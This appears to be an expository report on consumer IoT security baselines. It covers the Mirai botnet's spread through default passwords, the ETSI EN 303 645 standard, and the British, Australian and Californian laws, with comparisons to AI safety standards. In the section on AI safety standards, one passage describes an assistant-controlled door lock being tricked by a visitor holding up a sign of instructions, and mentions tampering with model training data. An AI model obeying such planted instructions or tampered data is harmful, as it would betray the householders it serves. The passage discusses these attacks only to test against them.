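# Consumer IoT security baselines and the adoption of AI safety standards

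## Insecure home devices and the idea of a baseline

A consumer internet of things (IoT) device is a household product that connects to the internet or a home network, such as a camera, speaker, toy or door lock. Many of these products are sold with poor security, and since 2018 governments have pressed their makers to meet a baseline, which is a short set of minimum requirements meant for every product in the class, whatever its risk. Britain began with voluntary guidance. Technical standards followed, then labels on boxes, then laws. Governments and standards bodies are now trying something similar for artificial intelligence, with many of the same tools, so the history of the device baseline is useful evidence about how such efforts go.

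### The Mirai botnet

Legislators took up the security of home devices because of a series of attacks in the autumn of 2016. Malicious software called Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control. Its operators used the botnet for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send one target more traffic than it can handle.

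Mirai spread by a crude method, which *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) reconstructs from the malware's source code and seven months of network measurements. An infected device probed random internet addresses to find machines that accepted remote logins over Telnet, an old protocol without encryption. When one answered, the malware tried ten username-and-password pairs, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. These were mostly factory settings, such as "123456" for one brand of camera and "00000000" for a Panasonic printer. If a pair worked, the device sent the address and the password to a server. A separate program then logged in and installed Mirai, and the newly infected device began scanning for others.

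Each time Mirai contacted a device, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If every pair was equally likely to be tried, a device with a listed password had about a one-in-six chance of being compromised on one contact and a more than 80 percent chance after ten. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 834 devices scanning within the first minute, 11,000 infections within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The botnet stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 devices through September. Restarting a camera wiped the malware from its memory but left the factory password unchanged, so the camera could be infected again.

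On 21 September the botnet hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on his site. Akamai, which had been protecting the site, dropped it because of the cost. According to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025), Paras Jha, one of Mirai's two creators, admitted to a friend that a customer had rented the infected devices and paid for the attack. A month later, with the source code already public, someone used a Mirai botnet to attack Dyn, a company that translated web names into network addresses for other firms. The attack took down Dyn, along with Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and Reddit. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting the PlayStation gaming network and that Dyn's other customers were affected incidentally.

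The owners of the infected cameras mostly lived in different countries from the people harmed by the attacks. Half of the infections were in South America and Southeast Asia, while half of the targets were in the United States. American regulators had no authority over cameras in Colombia, for example, where regulators had little reason to worry about attacks on American services such as Netflix.

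The botnet spread through a software flaw in home routers as well as through passwords, though popular accounts often mention only the passwords. It reached its peak of about 600,000 devices only in late November, after a variant began to exploit the flaw. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers lost service, could send a patch to its routers automatically, and the infections soon receded. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that random factory passwords would be a first step and that later attackers would target software flaws instead. A baseline that covered only passwords would have been out of date a little over two months after the first big attack.

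### Why nobody paid for security

Giving each camera a unique password is cheap. In a perfect market, according to *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (Chen and Urquhart, 2021), whoever could prevent a harm at the lowest cost would do so, and everyone else who gained would compensate them. Here that is plainly the camera maker, yet many makers did nothing. Economists explain this by two market failures, which can each be illustrated with small invented numbers.

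When buyers can't tell which devices are secure, makers have less reason to pay for security. Suppose two cameras each cost £20 to make and sell for £30, and one maker spends another £1 per camera on a unique password and a way to deliver updates. A buyer who wants a camera for a nursery would happily pay £3 extra for that protection, but she can't recognise it because the boxes look alike and both are labelled "secure". She therefore pays £30 for either. The careful maker earns £9 a camera while the careless one earns £10, so the careful maker soon drops the protection. The buyer goes without something that is worth £3 to her and costs £1 to provide, because no maker can credibly show her that its camera has it.

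The British government gave this "asymmetric information problem" as a main reason for legislating, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the official assessment of the costs and benefits of a law. Inspecting a device after purchase hardly helps. Many devices have no screen or keypad on which to change a password, and only one in five consumers in a survey for the department checked for default passwords at all. The department also cited research that counted up to 43 separate things an owner should do to keep a device secure over its lifetime. (Whether buyers pay more once a label shows them the difference is a separate matter, and the answer depends on the label.)

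Now suppose the buyer knows exactly how secure the camera is, and points it at a bird table, so she has no privacy to lose. If the camera is insecure, a botnet will use it, which will cost her 20p in electricity and bandwidth and cost strangers £5 in outages. Spending £1 on security would prevent this £5.20 of harm. But she gains only 20p from the fix, so she won't pay £1 for it, and a maker who adds it to the price loses the sale. Across 100,000 cameras, the owners are £80,000 better off without the fix, while the strangers lose £500,000. The strangers could in principle pay the owners to buy better cameras, but Dyn could not have found 100,000 camera owners on several continents, and before the attack it didn't know that it needed to.

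A few weeks after the Dyn attack, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued before the US Congress that owners of insecure devices don't care because a hijacked camera still works as a camera, and that sellers don't care because they have moved on to newer models (Schneier, 2016, *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*). He called the result "a form of invisible pollution" and said that only regulation would fix it.

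Badiei, Adams and Kane (2017) disputed this in *Markets vs. Mandates*, a paper for the free-market R Street Institute. They pointed out that harm to third parties doesn't by itself prove that a market has failed. In their example, an insecure device costs its owner $100 and everybody else $100,000, while securing it costs $50. The owner buys the security out of self-interest, which also protects everybody else for free. The logic is right, but the outcome depends on whether the owner's own loss is larger than the price of the fix and whether the owner knows it.

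Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what the Mirai attacks cost the owners of the devices that took part, counting only electricity and bandwidth. For the attack on Krebs the total was $323,973.75, or $13.50 a device, as reported in The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018). For the attack on Dyn it was $115,307.91, or a little over a dollar a device if about 100,000 took part, as Dyn's own analysis found. A loss of $13.50 would easily justify a £1 fix, which would support Badiei and colleagues if owners could tell they were losing the money. But electricity bills don't show how much power a botnet used, and on a flat-rate internet connection the extra traffic adds no visible cost. Hidden quality therefore removes the selfish motive in the cases where it might have been strong enough. The attacker, meanwhile, spends between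 nothing and a few hundred dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2018), while victims lose five to seven figures.

Badiei and colleagues also argued, more practically, that manufacturers did respond to Mirai. The Chinese firm Xiongmai recalled 10,000 cameras, and Hikvision, Samsung and Panasonic moved to unique, complex passwords by default. This is evidence that bad publicity influences companies with a reputation to protect. But the recall was small compared with a botnet of 200,000 or more devices, and new passwords on new models did nothing for devices already in use. Badiei and colleagues thought it impossible to say for certain whether the market had failed, and preferred to debate the costs and benefits of particular rules. That is a fair challenge to any baseline, and one reason to keep a baseline short.

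### One camera, six instruments

The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) was an early attempt at such a list. It has thirteen guidelines and prioritises three: no default passwords, a public way for outsiders to report security flaws, and software updates. These priorities closely reflect incidents of the time. Mirai was the reason for the guideline on passwords, and Mirai and its router variant were the reason for the one on updates. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport describes a case that shows why reporting matters. Security testers found that strangers could locate children through their smart watches, about a million of which were in use, but the testers could not reach the manufacturer to report the flaw. David Rogers, who worked on the code, summed up the attitude behind it as "this is the bar" in TechRadar's *New internet of things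 security code aims to stamp out Mirai*.

How much a security baseline matters depends on what happens to products that fall below it, such as a £30 camera that leaves the factory with the password "admin".

A code of practice is guidance that a public body issues or endorses, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a law gives it force. The camera breaches the first guideline of the British code without consequence, and its maker may never have heard of the code.

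A standard is a more exact document that a standards body agrees through a formal procedure. The most important one here is EN 303 645, from the European standards body ETSI. Its numbered provisions are either requirements ("shall") or recommendations ("should"), and a maker who skips a recommendation has to record why. The standard is still voluntary, but a retailer can now require compliance in a purchasing contract, and an engineer can say definitely that a particular camera doesn't comply.

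Checking whether a device meets a baseline's provisions is called conformity assessment. The maker can do this itself and declare the result, or pay an outside laboratory, which might unpack two cameras, compare their passwords, then reset both and compare again. ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security Road Map* lists a companion specification that can be used for either route. A maker's declaration is much cheaper than a laboratory test and just as good if the maker is honest, but worthless if not. Manual testing is too slow and expensive to cover the range of devices on sale, according to *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (Schöttle, Janetschek and colleagues, 2025).

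A label addresses hidden quality by putting the result on the box. If the label is voluntary, the maker of our camera doesn't apply for one, and shoppers have to work out what a missing label means. A label also does little about the harm to strangers, since a buyer who can see that a camera is insecure may still buy it to save the pound.

A law can deal with both problems because it takes the decision away from buyers and sellers. The UK government's factsheet *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Bill* explains that before Britain legislated, a smart television had to meet rules on overheating and electrical interference but none on cyber harm. Once a law bans default passwords, nobody may sell a camera that has one, and the duty to comply can fall on importers and distributors as well as on a manufacturer who may be overseas.

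Market surveillance means that an authority checks products already on sale. For example, an official might order a camera online, find that the password "admin" works, and start proceedings. According to a UK Parliament paper on the British bill, this job falls to the Secretary of State or a delegated enforcer, with powers to monitor, investigate and act. Where makers assess their own products, these checks are the main safeguard against untrue declarations of compliance.

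In practice, governments combine these instruments. A law may refer to a standard, and a label may require a laboratory test. Two countries with the same written baseline can therefore impose very different requirements on the same manufacturer.

### What people mean by an AI safety standard

Suppose the camera's maker adds an assistant that answers questions about who came to the door. The assistant is built on a model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. People use the phrase "AI safety standard" for three kinds of rules, which would apply to this product in quite different ways.

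The AI safety standards most similar to the device baseline are cyber security baselines for AI systems, which deal with attackers. For a door lock controlled by an AI assistant, they would have the maker check that a visitor can't unlock the door by holding up a sign with instructions for the assistant, or that nobody has tampered with the data used to build the model.

Risk-management standards cover a company's internal procedures: who decides what the assistant may do, how the company records the assistant's mistakes, such as identifying a neighbour as a burglar, and when someone reviews them. An auditor checks these procedures, so a company can pass the audit and still sell a mediocre product.

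Other duties fall on the frontier developer and concern the underlying model. A law of this type requires the developer to publish a safety framework, which describes how it tests for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it does when it finds them. The developer must also follow the framework. But each developer writes its own, so two companies can obey the same law while holding themselves to different limits, whereas a ban on default passwords sets the same rule for every device maker.

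Several jurisdictions are working on rules of all these kinds at once, and it is unclear whether the rules will converge. Schneier argued in 2016 that because most of the cost of software is in development, a manufacturer that has to improve a device for a few large markets will sell the improved version everywhere rather than maintain two. If he was right, device rules will tend to converge, and a handful of countries can set them for the world. The argument seems to apply to AI models too, since they are also very expensive to develop and cheap to copy. It doesn't extend to paperwork, because a company can ship one product worldwide and still face a different test, form and regulator in each country.

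The other question is what makes companies adopt a standard. A company can endorse one just by issuing a press release. Uptake, the share of companies or products that meet the requirements, is harder to measure than endorsement and often much lower. For devices, there are now several years of evidence on what raises or lowers it.

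## Writing and testing the baseline

To measure uptake, people need an agreed text. The device baseline went through five versions between 2018 and 2024, and some small changes in wording determine whether a camera passes.

### From a British code to a European Standard

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport drafted the British code with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on computer security. It published the draft in March 2018 in a report called *Secure by Design*, and the final code in October after hearing from companies, academics and consumer groups. The final code kept the same thirteen guidelines, each a short paragraph under a heading such as "Keep software updated".

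In February 2019, ETSI's technical committee on cyber security rewrote the British code's guidelines as a technical specification, TS 103 645. This gave them a wider reach, since a British code has little influence on a manufacturer in Shenzhen that sells in forty countries. The process took just four months, partly because a technical specification needs only the approval of the committee that writes it.

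National standards bodies must approve a European Standard by vote. The public enquiry on ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (EN 303 645, 2020) ran from November 2019 to February 2020, and the vote ran from 20 April to 19 June. The national bodies then had until 31 March 2021 to publish the text as their own standard and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. This requirement applied only to standards, so European countries could still choose different laws and labels.

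The content also grew at this step, which the change history in the later revision, ETSI (2024), describes as an "expansion to 68 provisions". The committee drew on the British report, a German specification, and guidance from the EU's cyber security agency and the mobile operators' association. *Etsi releases test rules for IoT security standard* (Rogerson, 2021) reports that testing institutes and government bodies took part alongside industry and academics.

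The 2020 standard loosened the best-known rule. The British code called for unique passwords that nobody could reset to a universal factory value, but the 2020 standard applies its password rule only "in any state other than the factory default". A camera may therefore leave the factory with the password "admin" if its owner has to replace it during set-up.

In 2020 ETSI expected that future revisions would turn recommendations into requirements as products became more secure. That hasn't happened so far, at least in the technical specification that ETSI revised in January 2024, where none of the 35 recommendations became a requirement. The revised text has three more requirements, one of which comes from splitting an old requirement in two. The other two concern privacy. A device must store a record of its owner's consent, and the maker must limit the personal data it uses and delete what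 it no longer needs. ETSI said the revision was meant to improve "applicability and testability". The national bodies then considered a European Standard based on the specification in a combined enquiry and vote, and ETSI adopted the 2024 edition of *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* on 11 September.

### Thirteen headings and their exceptions

The 2020 standard kept the thirteen British headings and added a chapter on data protection. Its 68 provisions (33 requirements and 35 recommendations) are spread very unevenly across the headings.

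| Heading | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No universal default passwords | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Manage reports of vulnerabilities | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Keep software updated | 7 | 9 |
| 4. Store passwords and keys securely | 4 | 0 |
| 5. Communicate securely | 4 | 4 |
| 6. Minimise exposed attack surfaces, such as unused connections | 3 | 6 |
| 7. Ensure software integrity | 0 | 2 |
| 8. Keep personal data secure | 2 | 1 |
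| 9. Make systems resilient to outages | 0 | 3 |
| 10. Examine telemetry, the usage data that devices send back | 0 | 1 |
| 11. Make it easy to delete user data | 1 | 3 |
| 12. Make installation and maintenance easy | 0 | 3 |
| 13. Validate input data | 1 | 0 |
| Data protection chapter | 4 | 1 |
| Record a reason for each recommendation not met | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **35** |

Four of the thirteen headings contain no requirements. A camera can still conform if it can't detect tampering with its software and stops working whenever the internet connection drops, as long as its maker writes down why. The maker may publish these reasons or keep them on file.

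Thirteen of the 33 requirements are also conditional. Most of the conditions are common sense. For example, a device needs unique passwords only if it uses passwords, and the manufacturer must explain what telemetry the device collects only if it collects any. The more important exception is for a "constrained device", one with physical limits that arise from its intended use, such as a window sensor with a battery that nobody can recharge or replace. Claiming that a device is constrained can remove six requirements. A constrained device needs no update mechanism and no defence against mass password guessing. If it has no update mechanism, the four requirements that updates be simple, timely, protected by good cryptography and checked for authenticity don't apply either.

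This was an obvious loophole. ETSI's 2020 text gave, as one example of a constrained device, a device with too little storage to update its software, and a maker could produce one by buying a smaller memory chip. The loophole mattered mostly for battery products, because a device with wired power that can run standard internet protocols and encryption never counted as constrained. The January 2024 revision narrowed the loophole by requiring the limit to follow from what the device is for. ETSI also added that economic reasons alone can't justify leaving out secure updates.

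### A smart camera under the provisions

Suppose a mains-powered Wi-Fi camera has a web login page, and every unit ships with the password "admin", which the owner can keep. The camera fails the baseline because its password after set-up might be neither unique to the device nor chosen by the owner. The maker can fix this without changing how the camera is manufactured, by requiring the owner to choose a new password during set-up.

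Suppose the maker instead prints a different password on each camera, using the last six characters of the camera's network hardware address. The passwords are unique, but the camera fails another requirement, that passwords resist automated attacks. The camera broadcasts its hardware address over Wi-Fi, so anyone nearby can work out the password.

A random six-digit number would solve that problem, but an attacker could still guess it. There are a million such numbers, and at ten guesses a second an attacker would get through them all in about 28 hours. The standard requires the camera to make this kind of guessing "impracticable", but ETSI set no figure for what that means. If the camera allows only one guess a minute, the same search takes almost two years, which most testers would presumably accept.

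For flaw reporting, the maker puts an email address for security reports on its website. This fails because a vulnerability disclosure policy must also include timelines for acknowledging a report and for sending status updates until the problem is resolved. The maker then promises to do both "quickly". That seems to pass under the January 2024 text, since ETSI gives "quickly" as an acceptable way to express a time.

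A researcher might then use the address to report a serious flaw, and the maker might acknowledge it and do nothing more. ETSI only recommends acting on reports in good time, and mentions 90 days as the usual period for a software fix. It separately requires security updates to be timely, but sets no deadline for them either. The policy would at least have given the testers of the children's smart watches someone to write to.

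The camera does reasonably well on updates if the owner can install them with one tap in a phone app, since automatic installation is recommended but not required. If the owner had to download a file, copy it to a memory card and hold down a button, a tester would probably decide that the update wasn't "simple for the user to apply". The camera would certainly fail if it installed any file sent to it over the network without checking where the file came from.

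The maker must also publish how long it will supply security updates, as either a length of time or an end date. "Regular security updates" on the box therefore fails. "Security updates until 31 March" passes, even if that date is next month, because the standard has no minimum period. A buyer who reads the date can at least avoid a camera whose support is about to end.

Finally, the camera has to encrypt live video on its way to the maker's servers, because ETSI lists a home camera's video stream as sensitive personal data. The standard doesn't cover the servers, so the camera would still conform if the maker left every customer's recordings on an unprotected server, though the maker might well be breaking data protection law.

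### What the laboratory checks

ETSI released the companion test specification, TS 103 701, in 2021. The assessment begins with paperwork from the maker. Germany's federal cyber security agency, the BSI, provides templates for it, described in its *Consumer IoT*. In a conformance statement, the maker marks whether the device meets each provision, doesn't meet it, or falls outside its conditions. In a second document, the maker explains how the device does what the statement claims. For the camera's password, the entry might read "ten characters, drawn by a random number generator at the factory".

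The laboratory then runs the test cases for each provision. Some are done on paper, such as checking whether ten random characters would resist an automated attack. Others use the device itself, such as checking whether the camera's password has ten characters and looks random. Each test case ends in a pass or a fail, and one failed case fails the provision. A device conforms if it passes every requirement that applies to it and its maker has recorded a reason for each recommendation it doesn't meet. ETSI left certification out of the specification, so whoever runs the scheme decides whether the result leads to a certificate, a label or nothing.

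Even an outside test depends heavily on the maker's honesty. Suppose the camera's passwords look random but come from a secret formula applied to its hardware address. Anyone who extracts the formula from one camera can compute the password of every other. A laboratory that reads "random number generator" in the declaration and sees several random-looking passwords will probably pass the camera. It would have to take the software apart to find the formula, and ETSI limited the tests to basic effort and excluded invasive analysis. That limit is sensible for a £30 camera, but it means the test is not a thorough security audit.

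Software could take over some of the slow manual work. *Automating IoT Security Standard Testing by Common Security Tools* (Kaksonen, Halunen and colleagues, 2024) identified 56 test units in the specification that concern network attacks and assessed how many of them existing tools could carry out. Basic network tools could automate 52 percent, or about 29, and advanced tools up to 70 percent, or about 39, leaving about 17 to a person. The study excluded tests unrelated to network attacks. Full automation of the specification is some way off, but a regulator that wants to screen thousands of products for obvious failures could do much of that screening cheaply with the 29 or so tests that basic tools can automate.

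In *CERTIoT-6G*, Lempesis, Palmese and colleagues (2026) respond to this gap with a system that tests devices automatically from inside a mobile network. They tried it on a surveillance camera, a smart light and an environmental sensor. All three failed the encryption test because they sent some traffic unencrypted. The camera also sent out personal data and couldn't maintain its service under a flood of traffic. It resisted an attempt to intercept its encrypted connections, but the light did not.

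We can't learn much about the market from three devices, but the verdicts illustrate how testers can disagree. Lempesis and colleagues fail a device for any unencrypted traffic. The 2020 standard requires encryption for sensitive personal data and only recommends it for other personal data. It also has a general requirement to use good cryptography "to communicate securely", which one tester might apply to every message and another only to messages worth protecting. The flood test has a weaker basis in the standard. Lempesis and colleagues tie it to a recommendation that devices connect to networks in an orderly way, so a camera could fail their test and still conform.

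### Outcomes instead of methods

These disagreements come from ETSI's deliberate choice to make the provisions, in its words, "primarily outcome-focused, rather than prescriptive". They state a result, such as making password guessing impracticable, and leave the method to the maker. A prescriptive rule would specify the method, such as locking the camera for an hour after five wrong guesses.

There are good reasons to keep the baseline general. The same text has to cover door locks, toys and washing machines, and detailed password rules are of no use for a lock that opens by fingerprint. Methods also go out of date, which is why ETSI was reluctant to give exact advice on cryptography.

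The choice also made the text easy for other countries to adopt. According to ETSI, Finland, Germany, Singapore, India and Australia have all based national schemes or codes on the European Standard or its 2019 predecessor. ETSI has since written a security standard for AI in a similar form. A more detailed text would probably have been adopted less widely. *Common Cybersecurity Requirements in IoT Standards, Best Practices, and Guidelines* (Kaksonen, Halunen and Röning, 2022) compared 16 sources of requirements for connected devices. All 16 covered security design, interfaces, authentication, data protection and updates, but they differed in the subcategories. A standard that went into that detail would have had to choose between conflicting approaches, and countries that disagreed with its choices would have had a reason to write their own.

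Engineers bear part of the burden. Most device makers build on a platform, a ready-made chip with software from a supplier, and rely on the supplier's instructions. Baldrian and Hallett (2024), in *RTFM*, reviewed the documentation of nine such platforms for three security features that appear in several standards, including unique passwords. They found the documentation and example code relatively poor for all nine. They didn't look at user forums, where many engineers go for help, so they may slightly understate the help available. Still, an engineer at a small company can read that passwords must resist automated attacks and find no explanation of how to generate them. ETSI publishes a guide with example implementations, which should help engineers who know about it.

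The other problem is inconsistent testing. Kaksonen and colleagues warned in 2024 that generic requirements may lead to evaluations that vary between evaluators and between products. The test specification was meant to prevent this, but it is also generic. Germany found it too vague to use alone and added national rules in BSI's *Amendments for Conformance Assessments based on ETSI EN 303 645/TS 103 701*. For instance, the specification includes criteria for whether a device is simple to use, but only for information, while the German rules require laboratories to apply them. Laboratories elsewhere can use their own judgement, so the camera with the memory card might fail in one country and pass in another under the same wording. Schöttle and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was still no universal standard for assessing devices on a large scale.

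ETSI expected other standards to supplement the baseline with "fully testable" requirements for particular products, and has written one for home gateways. But much of the baseline's vagueness was avoidable. Testers may well disagree about what counts as "simple", "timely" or "impracticable", but they will agree on whether a password is unique or whether a maker has published an end date for security updates. The three requirements that Britain made law are mostly of this second kind. ETSI could have capped the rate of password guesses, or given makers seven days to acknowledge a report, and still let them choose how to comply. Accepting "quickly" as a timeline made the provision easier to pass without making it more useful to the person reporting the flaw.

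## Short legal duties in Britain, Australia and California

Britain, Australia and California have each made a small part of the device baseline compulsory. Britain's law is the most useful to study, because its regulator has published accounts of its work in the first two years.

### Why Britain gave up on voluntary action

Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published its voluntary code on 14 October 2018. Its *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019) opened less than seven months later, on 1 May 2019. Few manufacturers can redesign a product in that time, so this was hardly a fair test of the code.

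Judging by later evidence, however, the ministers' decision was probably right, if a little early. In July 2020 the responsible minister told Parliament that poor security practices were still "commonplace" in many cases (Hansard, 2020). In November 2023, five years after the code, a survey of 446 device manufacturers found that 76 percent still gave researchers no way to report a flaw.

The 2019 consultation offered three options for mandatory rules. Under two of them, shops could sell only devices with a security label that the maker filled in itself. The third, which became law, made the top three guidelines compulsory without a label. WiredGov's *DCMS announces new legislation to strengthen consumer IoT security* lists the three duties that the department proposed in January 2020 as part of a "staged approach". The department kept a voluntary label as an option until 2023, but ministers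 never adopted it.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*, many manufacturers that responded to the consultations said they would rather be regulated than compete on security. The Center, whose industry coalition took part in the process, cites no document for this. Ministers reported "widespread support" for a mandatory baseline, which is a weaker claim because the supporters may not be the companies that have to follow it.

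The claim is still plausible. If the law makes every camera maker spend £1 on security, they can all raise their prices without losing sales to a careless competitor. But companies that answer government consultations tend to be large, with reputations to protect, and many of them already met the top three guidelines. Regulation would cost those companies almost nothing and would mostly burden their cheaper rivals. We can therefore infer little from their support about what the maker of a £30 unbranded camera wanted.

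A second round of consultation in the summer of 2020 drew 110 responses, according to Mondaq's *Government publishes response to its call for views on proposals*. The law took effect on 29 April 2024, almost five years after the first consultation opened.

### What the PSTI Act requires

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act in December 2022. The Act lets ministers set security requirements by regulation, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The first three requirements, including the password rule, are in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) rather than in the Act. A later government can add a fourth without passing a new Act.

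These regulations cover most consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network, including smartphones. The official guidance for businesses, *Regulations*, lists the exceptions, which include medical devices, smart meters, electric vehicle chargers and most laptops. Ministers exempted cars and other vehicles in February 2025, mainly because other rules already covered their cyber security.

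Under the password rule, each password must be unique to the individual product or chosen by the user. As in the European Standard, the rule doesn't apply in the factory default state. The requirements for unique passwords are more exact than ETSI's. A maker can't use a series such as "password1" and "password2", or anything based on public information. It may derive passwords from serial numbers or similar identifiers only by encryption or a keyed hash, a calculation that nobody can reproduce without a secret key. A camera whose password is the last six characters of its network address is therefore illegal.

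The maker must publish a contact address for reporting flaws and state when a person who reports one will receive an acknowledgement and status updates. The maker must provide this information in English, free of charge and without requiring personal details. The maker doesn't have to fix the flaw. The January 2020 proposal would have required makers to act on reports in a timely manner, but the regulations don't.

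The law narrowed the guideline on updates in the same way. The British code recommended that makers keep software updated, but the law only requires them to publish a minimum period, with an end date, during which they will supply security updates. They can choose any period, although they can't shorten it once published. The duty covers only hardware and software that can receive updates, so a maker doesn't have to publish a date for a camera built without a way to update it. A maker that sells through its own website must show the date as prominently as the product's main features. The regulations include no equivalent duty for other companies' websites, where many people buy cameras.

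A maker can also comply by meeting four of the European Standard's 33 requirements: two on passwords, one on flaw reporting and one on publishing the support period. For flaw reporting, it can instead follow three paragraphs of an international standard on vulnerability disclosure. Since December 2025, certain Japanese and Singaporean labels also count. The regulations refer to the 2020 edition of the European Standard, so ETSI's revisions don't affect British law until ministers amend the regulations.

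ETSI's requirement to make password guessing impracticable isn't one of the four. A camera with a random six-digit password and no limit on guesses could probably comply by this route, even though an attacker could find the password in little more than a day.

Each product must come with a statement of compliance, in which the maker declares that it has met the requirements. No laboratory has to check this. The statement can be digital, and the government has left businesses to work out how a digital statement can "accompany" a product. Makers and importers must keep a copy for ten years, or for the whole support period if that is longer.

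Importers and retailers must make sure the statement exists and must stop supplying any product that fails the requirements. A shop that sells a Chinese factory's camera under its own brand counts as the manufacturer and has all the same duties. These rules matter because a British regulator can easily reach a British importer but may get no reply from a factory in Shenzhen.

The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only for companies with worldwide revenue above £250 million. The regulator can also issue a notice ordering a company to correct a product, and ignoring the notice is a crime.

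### Two years of reminders

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), Britain's product regulator, enforces the Act. In its first year of enforcement, OPSS assessed 82 devices and found that three-quarters of those covered by the law broke it to some degree. It reminded the businesses of their duties. In the second year, it assessed more than 100 products and checked over 200 flaw-reporting policies, which it described as "building evidence for future enforcement".

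OPSS has apparently not fined anyone under the PSTI Act. Its list of enforcement actions for April to September 2024 includes no case under the Act, and neither do its three later lists, which run to March 2026. The latest list has no heading for the Act. OPSS sometimes adds entries late, so a case could still appear.

The same lists include many enforcement actions under other laws. OPSS prosecuted the yacht builder Sunseeker over timber imports, and a court fined the company £240,000. In October 2025 OPSS banned the sale of a network cable because it burned more readily than its maker had declared. No company has publicly been banned from selling a camera with a bad password.

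OPSS's treatment of glassmakers is an even closer comparison. It inspected 28 British makers of toughened glass and found that none could at first produce a compliant declaration of performance, a document much like the statement of compliance. It formally warned 25 of the companies and served nine notices prohibiting supply. By March 2026, when it published the results, the companies had carried out 88 percent of the actions it required. OPSS found failure on a similar scale with connected devices, but it responded by sending reminders.

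There are some good reasons for the difference. Badly made safety glass can kill someone, and the glassmakers had long known the rules. OPSS also told device businesses in advance that it would take account of how new the law was. But makers being overseas can't explain the whole difference. In April 2025, OPSS served a recall notice on a Chinese seller of magnetic water balloons and the online marketplace removed the listing, so OPSS could do the same with a camera.

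Leniency was sensible in the first year but is harder to defend now, because a careless maker has less reason to expect a fine. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 cameras and saves £1 on each by ignoring the law. A £1 million fine would outweigh the £100,000 saving only if the chance of being fined were above one in ten. After two years without a published penalty, a maker could reasonably put the chance far lower. The law still has some force without fines, since a large retailer may refuse to stock a camera that has no statement of compliance. A seller on an online marketplace faces much less of this pressure.

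Ministers promised an interim review of the law after two and a half years, which would have been October 2026. In August, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), officials were still inviting manufacturers, importers and retailers to describe their costs and difficulties. The government doesn't appear to have published any findings since. The regulations themselves require a first full report by April 2029.

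The government is starting again with voluntary guidance for a different set of products. The PSTI Act covers consumer products, so an office printer or a meeting-room camera can fall outside it. techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device* (2026) reports that ministers announced a code of practice for such devices in April 2026. They will also study whether a certification scheme is feasible and assess possible regulation, after respondents told them to do more to encourage uptake. Business customers can write security into their purchasing contracts, which gives a voluntary code a better chance than it had with households. But makers who ignored the consumer code for five years are unlikely to pay much attention to this one.

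### Australia's near copy and California's "reasonable" security

Australia followed Britain in moving from a voluntary code to legislation. It published a code with thirteen principles in 2020, then passed the Cyber Security Act 2024, which lets ministers set standards for connected devices. The Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025 took effect in March 2026 and contain the same three duties as Britain's rules, in almost the same words. Australia also requires a statement of compliance, which suppliers must keep for five years.

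If a company breaks the rules, the Australian government can order it to comply, stop selling the product or recall it, and can publicly name it if it ignores a recall. The government can't fine a company just for selling a camera with a shared default password. On paper these powers are much weaker than a British fine of £10 million, but Britain's fines have so far made no visible difference. If the Australian government used its recall power even occasionally, it would probably frighten camera makers more than Britain has.

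California acted before Britain and Australia, passing SB 327 in 2018. The law took effect in January 2020 and requires the maker of a connected device to include a "reasonable security feature or features", suited to what the device does and what information it collects. Its only specific rule is that, if people can log in to a device from outside its local network, a unique password or a forced change of password before first use counts as a reasonable security feature. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so a customer whose camera is hacked can't sue under it.

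| | Britain | Australia | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | April 2024 | March 2026 | January 2020 |
| Passwords | Unique or chosen by user | Unique or chosen by user | Unique or changed before first use, as one way to comply |
| Contact for flaw reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published update period | Yes | Yes | No |
| General duty of security | No | No | "Reasonable" features |
| Statement of compliance | Yes | Yes | No |
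| Main sanction | Fines, notices | Notices, recalls | Action by public lawyers |

California's broad wording can cover problems that the British list misses. For example, some children's smart watches let strangers find out where a child was. The maker of such a watch would comply with the PSTI Act if the watch had a proper password and the company published a contact address and an update period. A Californian prosecutor could argue that a child's location needs better protection than that.

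The prosecutor would have to prove it, though, probably with expert witnesses, and the company could answer that the law itself calls a unique password reasonable. An engineer who wants to know in advance whether a watch complies can be sure only about the password. In practice, California's law may therefore work as a password rule with an uncertain threat of enforcement beyond it. Britain's duties are narrower but much easier to check, because an official can verify two of the three by reading the maker's website.

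The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comparative Analysis of National and Regional Product Cybersecurity Frameworks* (2026) finds that countries increasingly agree on baseline outcomes but differ in legal form and enforcement. These three laws fit that description. One camera design can satisfy all of them, since a maker that meets the British password rule will generally satisfy the Californian one too. But the maker can't use one set of paperwork for all three, and the consequences of failing to comply differ.

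### Three guidelines out of thirteen

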